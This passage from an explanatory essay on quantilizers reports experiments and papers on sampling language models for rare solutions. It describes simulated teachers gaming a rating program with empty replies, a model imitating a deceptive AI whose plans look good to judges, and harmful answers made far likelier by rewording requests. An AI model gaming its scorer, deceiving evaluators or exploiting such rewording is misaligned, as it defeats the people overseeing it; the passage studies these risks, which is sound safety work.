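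The 20-nat teachers learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the rating program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. These teachers also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the episode. The 10-nat teachers' budget was too small for complete silence, but they used most of it to move towards silence. In both cases, nearly all the divergence from the original model came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained a few silences, the original model predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

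Cohen and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Which it judged better | Which it judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher and original model | Original, 88.7% of the time | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher and original model | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| 20-nat teacher and 10-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

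A quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from its base distribution, so 10 nats corresponds to q ≈ 1/22,000 and 20 nats to q ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹. A task that needs q = 10⁻⁶ lies between the two. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to a student. They infer that their simulated teachers, though within 10 nats of the model, were more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data. When they doubled the conversation length but kept the same total budget, silence stayed about as frequent for teachers with a 10-nat budget and became more frequent for those with a 20-nat budget. A per-token limit would therefore mislead developers, because one early departure can change everything that follows.

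The evidence is modest. Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little. The behavior they found, a teacher ignoring a student, is also far from catastrophic. Still, optimization quickly found a simple, inhuman pattern that the model rarely produces when sampled. A quantilizer would limit how much more likely any one transcript could become, but at q = 2 × 10⁻⁹ that limit is a factor of 500 million.

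### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every theory of human behavior that is still plausible, using the same α-threshold rule as Bengio and colleagues' filter on harmful actions. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these theories gives it. Suppose two theories remain and there are three possible actions. One theory gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the system asks a person what to do.

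As with that filter, a small enough α very probably keeps the true theory in the plausible set, and the pessimistic imitator then never gives an action more probability than people do. A quantilizer built on this imitator gives each action at most 1/q times the imitator's probability, and therefore at most 1/q times the human probability. This removes δ from the bound, so the probability of catastrophe is again at most ε/q, apart from the small chance that the true theory dropped out of the plausible set.

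Pessimism causes the most trouble on hard tasks. Suppose that under nine plausible theories people would find a solution one time in a million, and under a tenth theory they would find one only one time in a billion. The pessimistic imitator uses one in a billion, so a reliable quantilizer needs q = 10⁻⁹, and with ε = 10⁻⁹ the bound is vacuous again. Theories of human behavior are likely to disagree most about what people hardly ever do. Asking for help doesn't solve the task either, because the person who answers will give an ordinary human response, which fails almost every time.

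People must also be available to answer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have a finite sum, so the questions become rarer but may never stop. If the probability falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, for example, it satisfies the theorem, and the system still asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. In the extreme case, the theories agree on nothing and the system always asks.

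No one knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant theory. They also expect any such system to be at best "decently-superhuman", because a limit that excludes radically inhuman behavior also excludes some very good behavior.

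### What a tiny q draws out of a language model

A language model imitates everything in its training data, which includes much more than careful people's work. Jermyn points out in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that someone who only thinks of themselves as good would fit his prompt about a good person equally well. Ordinary sampling mostly produces text like that of typical authors. A tiny q shifts the mixture toward whichever kind of author scores well most often.

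Answers that a language model writes in the voice of an AI make up a larger share of the solutions on hard tasks, just as drastic steps do. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are in the voice of an advanced AI system, and 1 in 100 of those succeed. If answers in human voices succeed equally often, 0.1% of the solutions a quantilizer keeps are in the AI voice. If answers in human voices succeed one time in a million, 91% are.

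If the language model imitates a deceptive AI, the score gives little protection. Training data contains a lot of fiction and argument about AI systems that pretend to be helpful, and a model that imitates such a character well would write a plan that looks good to the people judging it. That plan may rank above honest attempts. Ordinary use would rarely reveal this character, because it appears at most once in thousands of answers.

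Web text collected since chatbots came into wide use includes their output, usually without a label, so a model trained to continue web text partly imitates other models. Some developers also train on AI output deliberately through distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger model's answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns it lacked and widen the range of problems it solves. For a quantilizer, this raises the solution rate p and allows a larger q. But the base distribution then consists partly of another AI system's behavior, so evidence that people seldom cause catastrophes no longer applies to it.

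Designers can trim the strangest outputs with top-p sampling. Yue and colleagues set top-p to 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This removes many glitches, but also any solution that depends on one surprising choice, as AlphaGo's move 37 did. It also raises the probability of the tokens it keeps, by a factor of up to 1/0.95 at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, that can multiply a text's probability by about 10²², so a designer who counts only the quantilizer's factor of 1/q would badly underestimate how far the system has moved from the original model.

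### How rare solutions are in practice

Researchers have measured solution rates by asking a model the same question thousands of times. An early study, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024), drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and counted the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Task | Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts | Automatic check |
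|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | Test cases |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | None for the reasoning |
| Real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) | Unit tests |

These models are weak by current standards, and newer ones would solve the same problems more often. But even a weak model often has a solution somewhere in its distribution, and a quantilizer with a small q could use it. For the problems that Gemma-2B never solved in 10,000 attempts, the success rate is probably below three in 10,000, but the data don't show whether it is 10⁻⁵ or zero. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem.

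Picking the correct answer out of the samples is also hard. A proof checker settles whether a formal proof is valid, and test cases do nearly the same for programs. Word problems have no such tool, so Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and a learned score. When they went from 100 to 10,000 samples, the share of MATH problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but accuracy with the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra samples helped little because the score usually failed to pick out the rare correct ones. For such tasks, designers gain little from setting q much below 0.01, while the safety bound keeps getting worse as q shrinks.

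Automatic checks can also be wrong. Of the SWE-bench Lite problems, 11.3% had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same answer, and for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Unit tests also check only what a program does on the tested inputs, so a harmful program can pass them. Selection works best on tasks like finding formal proofs, where a quantilizer's protection matters least because a proof can hardly conceal harm and the system's designers could simply maximize.

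*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how solution rates vary across problems. If a problem has solution rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. The failure rate averaged over many problems falls much more slowly, as a power law k⁻ᵇ. The paper proves that this happens when the distribution of solution rates follows a power law near zero, so that a small fraction of problems have extremely low rates. Data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems fit this description.

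If the share of problems with a solution rate below q is roughly proportional to qᵇ, there is no single threshold at which tasks become too hard. If b were 0.3, each halving of the share of problems that a reliable quantilizer can't solve would require a q about ten times smaller, which would make the cost bound k/q about ten times larger.

Nobody can measure the rates in this tail directly, because 10,000 samples can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁸. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a curve to the whole distribution of success rates, using the fraction of problems with no successes as evidence. On synthetic data, this method cut the error in estimating b by about a factor of ten. The fitted curve predicts how many problems are extremely hard, which could help designers choose q, but it doesn't give the success rate for a particular unsolved problem.

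### Whether training can replace sampling

Developers seldom draw a million samples per question. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to make correct answers common. Yue and colleagues asked whether this gives a model new abilities or only better access to old ones. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k answers was correct.

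The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. The original models also solved some of the hardest questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, within 2,048 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already produce and loses some of the rarer ones.

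Lucky guesses could explain part of this, since a model that answers a mathematics question hundreds of times may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the models rarely got right. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the original model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On AIME, five out of six did, excluding one unclear case. The same trend appeared in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

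*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if training follows a curriculum, an order of problems chosen to help the model learn.

The two positions differ in degree for a quantilizer's guarantee, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. An ability "beyond the base model" therefore means solutions that were too rare to find. If reinforcement learning makes a solution with a base probability of 10⁻¹² common, it raises that probability about a trillionfold, and any limit on harm derived from the original model is vacuous. If Yue and colleagues are right, the increases are smaller, perhaps a factor of 100 for a solution that the original model found in a few hundred attempts. Either way, reinforcement learning doesn't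 cap how much more likely a harmful answer may become. Yue and colleagues describe even the KL penalty as optional in the standard algorithm.

### How rare harmful outputs are

Repeated sampling shows that the tail of a model's output distribution also contains harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models trained to refuse harmful requests 313 of them, such as one for help with a deceptive email. They compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

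| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in attempts to get frontier models to answer 159 forbidden requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across requests followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of requests that almost never succeeded.

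These are harmful texts written in response to harmful requests, which are very different from catastrophes in response to ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues say that a typical innocent prompt has a negligible chance of producing the milder faults they also studied, flattery and invented facts. Still, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ needs a catastrophe rate of about 10⁻⁹, and safety training evidently leaves some behaviors at a rate of 10⁻⁴, which a single attempt would usually miss.

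Angell and colleagues also estimate such rates by altering a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sampling from the altered version, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and can estimate a rate of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Designers could use it to estimate ε without billions of trials, but they should be cautious about the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues could check theirs against only 10,000 ordinary samples, which are too few to measure rates far below 10⁻⁴. The method also relies on another language model to recognize harm, and on the altered model producing the kinds of harm that matter.

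Their most troubling result is that rewording a question can greatly raise the probability of a harmful answer. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹². Among 25 harmless-looking paraphrases, the highest probability was 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 300 million times higher. If designers took the first figure as ε, the bound at q = 10⁻⁶ would be five in a million. With the second, it would be 1,500. A catastrophe rate measured for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the same task in slightly different words, and every change to a quantilizer's prompt changes its base distribution.

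A second line of work estimates how many answers a model can give before the first unsafe one. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) predict a minimum number of safe answers for each prompt, and the prediction is meant to hold for 90% of prompts. Their best method came close to that target with the small model Llama 3.2 1B on 99,442 prompts for testing toxic language. They could check at most 2,400 answers per prompt. To illustrate why rarer cases can't be measured directly, they mention that a prompt might need about 10⁸ answers before an unsafe one becomes likely. The 90% is an average over prompts like those in the test, so it may not hold for the unusual prompts that a hard task requires.

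*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test questions to the much larger number of questions a deployed model will receive. The forecasts assume that past questions resemble future ones and that the test set reaches far enough into the tail. The paper also discusses the alternative of searching for bad behavior with an optimizer, which can find behavior too rare ever to come up in practice. For an ordinary chatbot, such a finding is a false alarm. With q = 10⁻⁶, however, an output that the model gives once in a billion answers can appear once in a thousand, so designers of a quantilizer would have to take such findings seriously.

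### The cost of 1/q samples

A small q also costs money, because finding one answer from the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples. Brown and colleagues paid $0.0072 for each attempt at a software bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and $0.17 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2024 prices. Drawing 1/q samples for a single bug would therefore cost $0.0072/q with DeepSeek and $0.17/q with Claude. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek solved 29.62% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude solved 26.70% for $51.

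| q | Samples | Cost at $0.0072 each | Cost at $0.17 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | $0.72 | $17 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | $72 | $1,700 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | $7,200 | $170,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | $7.2 million | $170 million |

Brown and colleagues note that generating many answers to one prompt is more efficient than serving many users, so the real figures could be lower. Drawing 100 million samples and choosing among the best 100, to stay close to a true quantilizer, would multiply the figures in the third row by 100. Fixing a bug is also a short task, and longer ones would cost more per attempt. If one attempt at a research plan cost $100, a million attempts would cost $100 million. A government might pay that much for a cure for cancer, but few others would pay it for any task.

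Scoring the samples can take more work than producing them. A person who spent one minute scoring each of a million answers would need about eight working years. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested training a new model on the selected answers, so that developers would do the sampling and scoring only once. But collecting 1,000 training examples from the top millionth would take a billion samples.

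Some checks also require carrying out the candidate, such as running a program or testing a chemical. If one sample in a billion is catastrophic, a million samples contain 10⁻³ catastrophes on average, which equals the bound ε/q for q = 10⁻⁶. Normally the quantilizer reaches that bound only if every catastrophe is also a solution. But if the check carries out each candidate in the real world, the system runs the full risk even if it never selects a harmful one, so the designers would have to test every candidate where it can do no damage.
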